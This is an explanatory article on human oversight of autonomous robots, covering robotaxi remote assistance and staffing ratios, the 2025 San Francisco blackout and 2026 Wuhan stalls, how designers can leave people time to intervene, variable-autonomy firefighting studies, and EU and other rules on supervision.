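A remote driver steers and brakes, so one person can drive only one vehicle at a time, a fan-out of one. In remote assistance, a person advises or authorises a robot that still steers itself. A robotaxi company can have far fewer staff than cars only if it relies mostly on assistance.

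In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can give information or advice but can't drive the trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, it is meant to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway. In a typical request described in Motional's letter, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops and proposes a plan. The agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage, and the car carries it out only if its sensors show the way is clear.

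| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | The most they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median of 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Suggest a path; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 3 km/h |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Drive the car at up to 16 km/h as a last resort |
| Zoox | Several centres in the US | 333 ms at worst | Suggest a path |
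| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Suggest or approve a path |

Some of the delays come from follow-up answers published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the inquiry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Delay matters less for advice than for remote driving, because a car waiting for advice still reacts to its surroundings. Tesla's remote driving is the exception in the table, and an operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped and other remedies have failed. Waymo said in February that, outside training, it had never used its tool for moving cars remotely.

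Advice can still have serious consequences. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous suggestions. But Markey's office points out that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Software can reject advice that conflicts with its sensor data, but it is less able to do so when it requested help because that data was unclear.

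Waymo's agents also don't watch the cars between requests. Each agent answers a question, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from any other car. This avoids the loss of attention that comes from watching one machine all day, but the agent has to understand a new scene each time. If a car makes a mistake without detecting it, no agent will notice.

### How many cars per person?

None of the seven letters gives a ratio of staff to vehicles, and Markey's office reports that every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. But Waymo (2026) stated on its website that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The number of cars on the road per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

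Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. Even if agents never paused, they could spend no more than about 106 seconds on the average ride, so people can't be secretly driving the cars most of the time. Agents could still be handling one or two short requests on every ride, so Markey's question about frequency remains unanswered.

The ratio may have changed since. By August, Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, where they kept meeting situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The kind of request can change too. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026, because the cars had learned to drive around them. If the remaining requests are harder, each will take longer,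 and the fan-out will rise less than expected from the improvement in the software.

### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 successful crossings at dark signals that day.

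Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars operated for hours without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions where the signals were out. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park its cars or recall them to depots.

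Nobody could have predicted this from average demand, because a fleet with enough staff for the day can still run short in an hour. Suppose each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a full minute of help, which probably overstates the work, and they had been spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension. About 19 agents would have been busy at any moment, so Waymo would have had staff to spare if about 70 were on duty, as in February. But if half of the crossings had come in the hour after 5 pm, Waymo would have needed 58 agents for them during that hour, while the same pool was serving other cities. These are assumptions, not Waymo's records.

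Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. If all of them had requested help at once and each had needed a minute from one of 70 agents, the last would have waited 11 minutes. The actual requests were more spread out, but some cars were also blocking others, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed in pictures from that night. Agents may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

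The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars stopped several times. Waymo adds that the count includes stops in ordinary congestion, unrelated to dark signals. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, 63 by SFCTA's count, someone had to fetch the car.

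Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative at a January hearing spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. According to SFCTA, at least three cars did so, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

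Waymo's hotline for first responders backed up, as its remote assistance queue did. The city's emergency department called the hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. People also had to retrieve cars by hand, and sometimes they were firefighters or police who had other work to do. A company could double its remote staff and still have too few people to answer the hotline or retrieve cars.

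Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The timeline largely supports this, since the cars could cross dark junctions and Waymo had about five hours of warning before the requests piled up. But making each car stop and wait for an answer was a design decision, and a fallback that is reasonable for one car that needs help works poorly when dozens stop at busy junctions.

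Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, and a Waymo director says in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. An alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. Reducing requests deals with the bunching better than hiring a few more agents would, but it means that no person checks the crossing any more. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, but they don't show that the confirmations never prevented a mistake.

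As a different remedy, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available if they are overloaded. In the formula's terms, this cuts the number of robots when I or W rises. It works best early in a blackout, because cars that have to leave the affected district still have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

### When nobody can answer

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at about 80 to 100. The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, and their safe fallback was to stop where they were. Other drivers rear-ended some of them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the SOS button nor the telephone in the car brought help. Police reported no injuries,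 according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

More agents could have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would have made no difference in Wuhan, where the cars couldn't reach them. A staffing ratio therefore means little unless the vehicle can also move out of the way without help. A draft Chinese standard from June requires cars to do this when remote assistance fails. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China resumed authorising robotaxis in July after a suspension of several months.

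### What 99.2 per cent of the distance leaves out

Delivery robots on pavements are slower and lighter than cars, so they can usually stop more safely and each operator can look after more of them. In Seoul, the delivery service Baemin's robots covered 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention, according to Rojas (2026) in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. Rojas takes the figure from a Korea Times report on Woowa Brothers, which operates the robots, so it is the company's own tally after two years of service, not a figure from an independent study.

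Woowa Brothers also reported that interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of what they were. One person now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The formula gives a rough check on this increase. A fan-out of three means N is twice I. If N became eight times longer and I stayed the same, the fan-out would rise to 17. To get beyond 20, the company would also have had to shorten each intervention or start with operators who had time to spare.

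The remaining 0.8 per cent is 8 metres in every kilometre, about the width of a small street. A robot could reach 99.2 per cent on a one-kilometre delivery even if a person steered it across the only road. Those 8 metres would account for more than half of the trip's risk if a metre of road were, on average, more than 124 times as dangerous as a metre of pavement. That is plausible where cars cross the robot's path, but Rojas gives no figures for where the Seoul interventions took place.

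Distance is also a poor measure of the operator's work, because a robot waiting at the kerb covers none. At 5 km/h, a kilometre takes 12 minutes. If a person spends one minute helping the robot over those 8 metres, they are needed for about 8 per cent of the trip time, ten times the share of the distance. That would limit one operator to about 13 robots, even if no two ever needed help at once.

Risky decisions can also fall within the 99.2 per cent. In Los Angeles, a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was controlling it remotely, and that software meant to predict pedestrians' movements had put it in the man's way. Measured by distance driven without intervention, those metres would count as a success. Serve has since reported that new software cut interventions by a third, which increases the average neglect time by half. To tell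 whether the robots also became safer, the company would need to count collisions and near misses while they drove alone, and report road crossings separately from pavement.

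## How does a designer choose a level that leaves room to step in?

A delivery robot may need no help for most of its route but need a person's help at one door. Designers therefore do better to choose a level of automation for each function than one for the whole machine. For each function, they have to ask whether a person could still change the outcome and what the robot should do if nobody responds.

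The procedure below uses the criteria that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed along with their four stages, and adds a time test and a safe fallback.

1. Split the task into functions.
2. Propose a level for each function.
3. Check what that level does to the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill.
4. Check how reliable the automation is and what a wrong action would cost.
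5. Check whether a person could intervene in time.
6. Decide what the robot does if nobody intervenes.
7. Test the design with the people who will use it, and stage some failures.
8. Change whatever failed and return to step 3.

Suppose a hospital wants ten wheeled robots to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, with one supervisor in an office. The designer's first proposal might be:

| Function | Proposed level | Reason |
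|---|---|---|
| Ordering the deliveries | Software recommends, pharmacist chooses | A mistake could delay an urgent medicine, and the pharmacist has minutes to decide |
| Choosing a route | Software chooses and reports if asked | A bad route costs a minute or two |
| Stopping for people | Robot acts, then reports | A collision can happen within seconds |
| Restarting after a stop | Robot proposes, supervisor approves | Someone may have fallen, and waiting is usually harmless |
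| Opening the drawer | Nurse opens it with a badge | The wrong person could take the medicine |

The restart rule fails at step 3. If each robot stops 30 times an hour, the supervisor gets 300 requests an hour. At 10 seconds each, they take up 50 minutes, and the supervisor will soon approve them without looking. The designer could let a robot restart by itself once its path has been clear for three seconds. The robot would then request approval only if it has touched something, has waited half a minute or may have detected someone on the floor. That cuts the workload, but the supervisor now depends on the robot to recognise a fallen patient.

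Step 4 can show that a seemingly low error rate is still too high. Suppose the robots' detector misses one person in 10,000. If each of the ten robots meets 500 people a day, the fleet will miss someone every two days on average. Most people would step aside, but a patient with a walking frame might not be able to.

The design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, is stricter. It lets designers automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. This rule works better as a burden of proof, where a designer who reduces someone's involvement has to show that the person can still do the rest of their job. Read literally, it would forbid the delivery robot, whose purpose is to save people from pushing a trolley.

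No formula combines these criteria into one answer. In a commentary that EE World quotes, Sheridan doubts that dividing work between people and machines can become a science, and expects design to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Some of the checks are simple arithmetic, though, and the time test can rule out a design before anyone builds it.

### The time test

A person can prevent harm only if the whole response fits into the time between the first sign of danger and the harm:

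time to harm > noticing + network delay + understanding + deciding + acting + robot's response

When designers add up the time needed to step in, they should count the full round-trip network delay and use slow human response times, because response times vary widely. If a supervisor usually takes 8 seconds but takes 25 on one occasion in twenty, a design that allows 10 seconds will fail on that occasion.

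Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and a person is standing 6 metres ahead. At that speed it will reach them in 4 seconds. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it takes about 1.1 metres to stop, which it would cover in 0.75 seconds at its original speed. The brakes therefore have to receive a command within 3.25 seconds for the robot to stop before it hits the person.

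| Arrangement | When the brakes get a command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation by an attentive operator | After 1.8 s | Stops 2.2 m short |
| Approval before each move | Never, once the move has begun | Safe only if the operator saw the person before approving |
| Veto by a remote supervisor | After 8 s | Hits the person at 4 s |
| Automatic stop, human decision to restart | After 0.2 s | Stops 4.6 m short |

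The 1.8 seconds for direct teleoperation consist of 0.5 for noticing, 0.3 for the network, 0.4 for understanding, 0.3 for deciding and 0.3 for acting. These figures are assumptions about an operator who is already watching the picture. Even this operator can safely look away for less than 1.5 seconds. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, the command must reach the brakes within about 1.1 seconds, so direct teleoperation fails too.

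Waiting for approval is safe because the robot isn't moving. But an operator who approves a 10-metre move has approved nearly seven seconds of driving, and someone may step out of a side room in that time. The designer could limit each move to one metre, but the operator would then have to approve 60 moves to get the robot down a 60-metre corridor. If each approval took 5 seconds, the trip would take 5 minutes and 40 seconds, instead of 40 seconds without stops.

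The supervisor's veto arrives four seconds after the collision. To give the supervisor enough time to prevent it, the designer could fit sensors that send an alert when a person is still 14 metres away, or slow the robot to about 0.7 metres per second. Either change would be enough only if the person stands still in plain view. A better display might save a second or two of the nearly five needed.

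With automatic stopping, the robot reacts when the supervisor would be too slow, and the supervisor then has time to find out why it stopped. The time test also applies while the robot is stopped. If it is blocking a bed that is being taken to an operating theatre, the delay may not cause harm for two minutes, so a supervisor who needs 8 seconds to step in can prevent it. The supervisor can therefore have real control over the restart, but can't act in time to prevent a collision if the detector misses someone. Any backup for the detector has to be on the robot.

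### What the robot does when nobody answers

A safe fallback is what the robot does if no person intervenes in time. Designers often have the robot stop, but a robot that stops in a lift can prevent people from using it.

The designer could program the hospital robot to stop and ask for help first. If nobody answers within 20 seconds, the robot moves at walking pace to the nearest marked bay, provided its sensors show a clear path. If it can't move safely, it releases its wheels so that a nurse can push it aside. This last step works without software, a network or a supervisor.

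A fallback must not depend on whatever has just failed. A robot that has to download the location of the nearest bay will have nowhere to go if the wireless network is down, so it should store the map on board. Designers also have to consider what happens if every robot falls back at once. Ten robots heading for a bay with room for two would create a new obstruction, which a test with a single robot would not reveal. The hospital can test for this by switching off the network on a quiet evening with the whole fleet running.

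### More than an emergency stop

The time test shows whether a person could step in, but the person also needs something useful to do. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) calls a system intervenable if people can see what it is doing, find out what they could change, and easily start, end or undo the change. An intervention in this sense is temporary, and the user can tell that the automation has resumed its usual behaviour afterwards.

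Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. The three easiest are:

- **Stop and resume.** A driver halts a car that is parking itself until a group of small children has passed. A nurse could hold the delivery robot while a bed goes by.
- **Take over in detail.** The driver parks by hand to keep the car off the soil around a tree. A porter could steer the robot round a spill.
- **Change a parameter for a while.** The driver makes the car turn back further from the tree, for this manoeuvre only. Ward staff could limit the robot to 0.5 metres per second during visiting hours.

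More demanding interventions include changing a setting to see what happens, scheduling a change for later, and adjusting one process when that affects several others. The ranking comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann hasn't tested it in experiments.

An emergency stop offers none of this. It ends the whole process, and the restart may be slow and awkward, so people hesitate to use it. They may let a doubtful process run, or work around it unofficially. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in lorries, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off at such places and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time, then signalled its return, would prevent this.

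A timer suits the brake assistant because the lorry is safer once the assistant is back on. A timer would be dangerous in the waste cell if a maintenance worker had paused the arm before going in, because the arm would start moving when the time ran out. Functions that only prevent harm can safely restart by themselves, but a function that moves something heavy should wait for a person to confirm that the area is clear. Robots still need an emergency stop, because a pause button that works through the robot's software may fail when the software does.

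Herrmann separates intervention from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. On a shared machine, keeping the two separate protects the next user. Someone who makes one stronger cup on an office coffee machine shouldn't change everyone else's coffee, and a night nurse should find the robot working as it did the night before. But if ward staff slow the robot every afternoon, the hospital should change the robot's normal afternoon speed. To notice the pattern, the hospital has to record the interventions and ask staff why they made them.

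### Changing the level during the job

Under variable autonomy, the level changes while the robot is working, and a person, the robot or both may start the change. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) proposed this as a way to achieve meaningful human control. It also has practical advantages. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, found that demands on the operator's attention reduced performance the most. It recommends adding autonomy gradually while keeping a person involved, partly because emergency services are often sceptical of robots that act alone.

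Researchers in the Netherlands have worked out one approach in detail with the Rotterdam fire service, which sends robots into buildings too dangerous for firefighters. People mostly steer these robots remotely. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) proposed that the robot should make routine decisions and pass morally sensitive ones to its operator. A decision is morally sensitive if it can affect someone's welfare, rights or values, as when firefighters may have to risk their lives to reach a victim. The robot explains why it is keeping or passing on a decision, and the operator can overrule it at any time.

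This depends on the robot recognising sensitive decisions. When it wrongly keeps one, the operator has to notice. Verhagen and colleagues classify what can happen each time the robot keeps a decision:

| | Decision was sensitive | Decision was not sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takes it over | Hit | False alarm |
| Operator leaves it to the robot | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses. If the robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions and the operator takes over seven of them, the hit rate is 70 per cent.

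Verhagen and colleagues discussed these measures with five specialists in meaningful human control. All five thought that misses indicate a lack of control when the system gives the operator more work than they can do. They also wanted to know why a miss happened. An operator who had too many messages to read needs a different robot, while one who didn't recognise a moral problem may need training. Two specialists considered false alarms unimportant. That seems too lenient, since an operator who takes over everything has a perfect hit rate but gets no help from the robot. Verhagen and colleagues later proposed a test that also counts how many takeovers were necessary.

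### Seventy-two people and two firefighting robots

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) then tried the idea in a simulation. Seventy-two people supervised robots that searched 14 offices for victims and fires. The decisions included whether to put out a fire before evacuating someone and whether to send in firefighters.

To estimate how sensitive each decision was, the researchers first asked expert firefighters which features of a situation mattered. They then had 54 people rate various situations and fitted a formula to the ratings for each type of decision. For sending firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim, it was:

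M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6, and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise.

Each person worked with two robots in turn. The less autonomous one passed on decisions with a score (M) above 3.5, and the more autonomous one passed on those above 5.0. The researchers set these thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which people in the survey became uncomfortable with a robot deciding. In a hot building with 60 minutes left and a victim far from the fire, M is 3.47 and both robots make the decision themselves. With 30 minutes left, M is 4.97 and only the less autonomous robot passes the decision on, but a minute later both do.

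The robots gave one of three explanations, depending on the group. Some people saw only the sensitivity score, others also saw how much each feature contributed to it, and the rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

The control score had five components: how much control people felt they had, their awareness of the situation, their understanding of the robot, whether they intervened when they should have, and whether they understood their moral responsibility. A person's score was the lowest of the five, so a strong sense of control couldn't make up for not knowing what the robot was doing.

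| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions passed to the person | 71% | 19% |
| Control score, average rank | 79 | 66 |
| Trust in the robot's morality, average rank | 76 | 64 |
| How rarely people overruled its allocations, average rank | 87 | 58 |

All three differences in rank were statistically significant, but people trusted the two robots' competence about equally and rescued similar shares of the victims. Low control scores were most often due to poor understanding of the robot, which was the weakest component in 39 per cent of cases.

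None of the explanations clearly raised the control score. But people who saw the possible consequences took over more decisions than the others, especially sensitive ones that the more autonomous robot had kept for itself. A designer who wants operators to step in on such decisions therefore has some reason to show them what could happen to the victim rather than a breakdown of the calculation.

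Part of the advantage in control comes from how the researchers measured it. The less autonomous robot passed every decision above 3.5 to people, so they could hardly miss one above 4.2. They could miss those decisions with the more autonomous robot, and each miss lowered their score. The result still shows a real benefit, because a design that leaves fewer mistakes to catch is easier to supervise, but it doesn't show that people were more alert. The participants came from a university and the researchers' own contacts, and they faced neither smoke nor exhaustion, so firefighters should try the system before anyone relies on the numbers.

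The same research has since moved to a physical system. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a firefighting robot that proposes its next stopping point, explains the choice and drives there by itself, so the operator no longer has to steer by camera through thick smoke. Verhagen concluded that the system still needs better software and that its users need training.

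### Do changing levels confuse people?

The obvious objection to variable autonomy is that people lose track of who is doing what, and the firefighting experiment provides some support for it. One robot left people with almost four times as many decisions as the other, yet only 53 per cent of them noticed a difference. Of the 38 who did, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot and 11 the more autonomous one. Operators who haven't noticed how many decisions the robot makes are poorly placed to judge whether it makes too many.

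Changing levels can also cause conflict between the operator and the software. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robot*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) tested a system in which either could switch levels. In simulation, people drove better, did better at a demanding second task and had a more manageable workload than when only they could switch. With a physical robot, however, the operator and software came into conflict over control. For example, the software might take over because the robot is moving slowly, even though the operator has slowed it down on purpose to look at something.

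Defenders of variable autonomy can reply that a fixed level also causes problems. An operator with only a joystick has to steer the robot down every empty corridor, and one who can only set destinations can't help when it gets stuck. Earlier experiments with remotely driven robots found that a system with switchable levels could outperform both joystick control and autonomy in various circumstances. If only the operator can switch levels, the level never changes without their knowledge, but an overloaded operator may not think to switch when it would help most.

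Designers can avoid much of the confusion by limiting mode changes. The hospital robot needs only two driving modes, autonomous and steered by hand, with a light that shows which is active. It could slow down, stop or ask for help at any time, but only a person could end manual steering, so the robot would never surprise the operator by driving off. The automatic stop would work in both modes, because a porter with a joystick may also fail to see someone in time. These limits answer the objection to silent and frequent changes fairly well. They help the fire service less, because its robot has to determine each time whether a decision belongs to the operator.

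### What person and robot need from each other

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and colleagues developed interdependence analysis, in which a designer works out how a person and a robot could help each other at every step of a job before assigning that step to either.

The designer lists the abilities that each step requires. For each ability, the designer records in a table whether the robot can manage alone, can manage but not reliably, needs help or can't do it at all. The designer also records whether the person's help would be essential, make the step more reliable or only make it faster. The designer then fills in a second table with the person doing the work and the robot helping.

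Each useful form of help has three requirements. Observability means each side can see the relevant state of the other and of the task. Predictability means each can anticipate what the other will do. Directability means each can influence the other's actions.

The hospital robot can enter a lift by itself, but it sometimes misjudges the space between passengers. A supervisor's help would make this step more reliable. The supervisor would need a camera view into the lift and a command that makes the robot wait for the next one, and the passengers would need a signal that the robot is about to move. A designer who specified only a level of automation would write that the robot enters lifts "with approval", and might never think of the camera.

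Working jointly may also help people judge how far to trust a robot. Verhagen found early evidence of this in simulated teams. However, the analysis relies on the designer's own estimates, and its tables get long for a complicated job. The tables also don't show how quickly help arrives, so the time test is still necessary. For example, a table may list a supervisor who needs 8 seconds to step in as a source of reliability for a step that goes wrong in 4.

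### Comparing levels before building the robot

Software can also check a design against a simulated person. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, treat each level of automation as a list of actions that the machine may take. One version of a car may only warn the driver, for example, while another may also brake. The method then has four steps:

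1. A program that imitates human perception, thinking and action, in cycles of 50 milliseconds, stands in for the driver.
2. A learning algorithm questions this program repeatedly and builds a much simpler model of how the driver may behave.
3. Other software treats the situation as a game. The automation chooses its permitted actions, while the driver and the surroundings may do anything the model allows. The software looks for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever they do.
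4. If it finds one, the designer tests the strategy against the full simulated driver. If it doesn't, the designer refines the model of the driver or gives the automation different actions.

The hospital robot is a simple example of such a game. Suppose the automation may only alert a supervisor, who takes up to 8 seconds to respond, and a person may appear 6 metres ahead. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers that distance in 4 seconds, so no strategy can guarantee avoiding a collision. If the automation may also brake, a winning strategy exists. The designer also has to make reaching the ward a goal, because otherwise the software may avoid collisions by keeping the robot in the pharmacy.

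The time test makes the same check by hand for one hazard. The formal method can examine long sequences, such as a driver who responds to a warning, drifts off again and then misses the next one. But its guarantee covers only behavior that the simplified model of the person can produce. Hajnorouzi and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simple driving scenario and had not yet applied the step that refines the model after a failure. For now, the method is more useful for ruling out unworkable levels than for certifying that a level works.

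### Checking the design against nine principles

A design can pass all these tests and still leave out someone who matters. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) presents nine principles drawn from research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and from related ideas about trustworthy and contestable systems. The table applies these principles to the imagined hospital robot.

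| Principle | Question for the hospital | What the check might find |
|---|---|---|
| Near and distant control | Do managers and designers have defined powers, as well as the supervisor? | Nobody has decided who may change the speed limit |
| Tracing | Does someone understand the robot and answer for it? | Yes by day, but not at night |
| Tracking | Does the robot respond to people's reasons? | It stops for people and slows down on request |
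| Whole system | Has the team included lifts, doors, network and staff? | Nobody has tested the lifts with two robots waiting |
| Design and evaluation | Does the hospital apply the same standard before and after launch? | It measures response times only during trials |
| Updating | Do problems lead to changes in the robot or in training? | Repeated speed limits lead to a review |
| Broad involvement | Have the people affected had a say? | Nobody has asked patients or cleaners |
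| Joint control | Does everyone know who is in charge of what? | The light shows the driving mode |
| Redundancy | Does a backup exist for each dangerous failure? | A bumper stops the robot if the detector misses someone |

The first, fifth and seventh rows are the easiest to overlook in a procedure focused on the robot and its supervisor. A cleaner might point out that wet floors lengthen the braking distance, which would change the time test. If the floor limits braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop instead of 1.1.

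Calvert found that redundancy was the one principle missing from earlier theory of meaningful human control. For the ten robots, if the bumper fails to prevent harm in one case in 100, independently of the detector, the fleet goes from one unprotected encounter every two days to one every 200 days. This estimate is too optimistic if the same thing defeats both, such as a foot that sticks out below the detector's view and under the bumper.

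Calvert derived the principles from published work and did not test whether designs that follow them are safer. The principles have no set thresholds, like the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, so they work best as questions to ask again after every change. For example, if a software update raises the robot's speed to 2 metres per second, a person 6 metres ahead is 3 seconds away instead of 4. Braking on a dry floor now takes one second of that, so a porter steering by hand who needs 1.8 seconds has only 0.2 seconds to spare.

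## What do laws and safety standards require?

Rules for robots set requirements for the person who supervises, the machine, and the organisations that build and use it. The requirements for the supervisor differ mainly in how much attention the person must give. Some rules require the person to drive or watch constantly, some to respond when the machine requests help, and some only to be reachable.

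| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Person | Machine | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, lane keeping | In force | Answers a request to take over | Stops if nobody responds | Manufacturer gets approval |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Not yet in force | Answers a request, or has no part in the driving | Reaches a safe stop by itself | Manufacturer makes a safety case and monitors cars in use |
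| German technical supervisor | In force | Is reachable and answers the car | Proposes manoeuvres and stops safely | Vehicle's keeper provides the supervisor and stores data |
| German remote-driving ordinance | In force as a trial | Drives, watching constantly | Stops safely if the link fails | Keeper gets the operating area approved |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed; main scheme planned for late 2027 | Answers a request, or is absent | Drives safely without monitoring | Authorised company answers for the driving |
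| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Is reachable and responds to alerts | Performs its own safety functions | Manufacturer assesses risks and enables logs |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Oversees as the risk requires | Lets people override and stop it | Provider designs for oversight |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | Voluntary; 2025 edition | Holds an enabling device during manual work near the robot | Stops when the person lets go | Integrator assesses the whole installation |
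| US Directive 3000.09, weapons | 2023 edition | Exercises "appropriate" judgement | Stays within the commander's intentions | Senior officials review new weapons |

None of these rules uses meaningful human control as its legal test.

### A supervisor who need not watch

The EU's Machinery Directive assumed that a mobile machine had a driver or an operator responsible for its movement, according to a paper on the Austrian Parliament's website. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces it in January 2027, adds the role of supervisor for autonomous mobile machines. The consolidated text (European Union, 2026) defines supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and sends limited orders.

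A hospital delivery robot would be a typical case. Its supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of how the robot is operating and moving, and an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen requires them to step in. The robot must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The supervisor has to be reachable but doesn't have to watch the screen constantly.

Through this function, the supervisor may only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position. The equipment must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the robot and its working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. This prevents supervisors from restarting a robot they cannot see. Read literally, the rule also blocks a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might most want to stop the robot.

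The robot therefore must be able to protect people by itself, and the Regulation requires its control system to perform the safety functions even when a supervisor is giving orders. This requirement is consistent with the time test, which the hospital's remote supervisor failed.

The short list of permitted actions is harder to reconcile with Herrmann's advice to give people more than a stop button. A supervisor could pause the robot while a bed goes by, but could not use this function to slow it down during visiting hours or steer it around a spill. Anyone who steers the robot counts as a driver, so different rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

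The Regulation also requires machines whose behaviour changes as they learn to stay within a defined task and space, to let people correct them at all times, and to communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. But it sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor and no minimum time that supervisors must have to respond. A manufacturer could therefore provide every required view and alert to a supervisor who has too many robots to use them.

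### Which robots does Article 14 cover?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. A robot's stop button would therefore not comply if it left the arm holding a canister over someone's head.

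The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as AI that serves as a safety component in running a water supply. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks, the date is 2 August 2028. Most robots with high-risk AI belong to the second group, but Article 14 reaches them by different routes:

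- **Surgical robots** fall under medical-device law, so Article 14 will apply to them directly.
- **Industrial and delivery robots** are machinery. The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the direct reach of Article 14, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- **Cars** follow vehicle law, whose authors only have to take the AI Act's requirements into account.
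- **Weapons** are outside the Act if their use is exclusively military.

A surgical robot on sale before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting Article 14, provided its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

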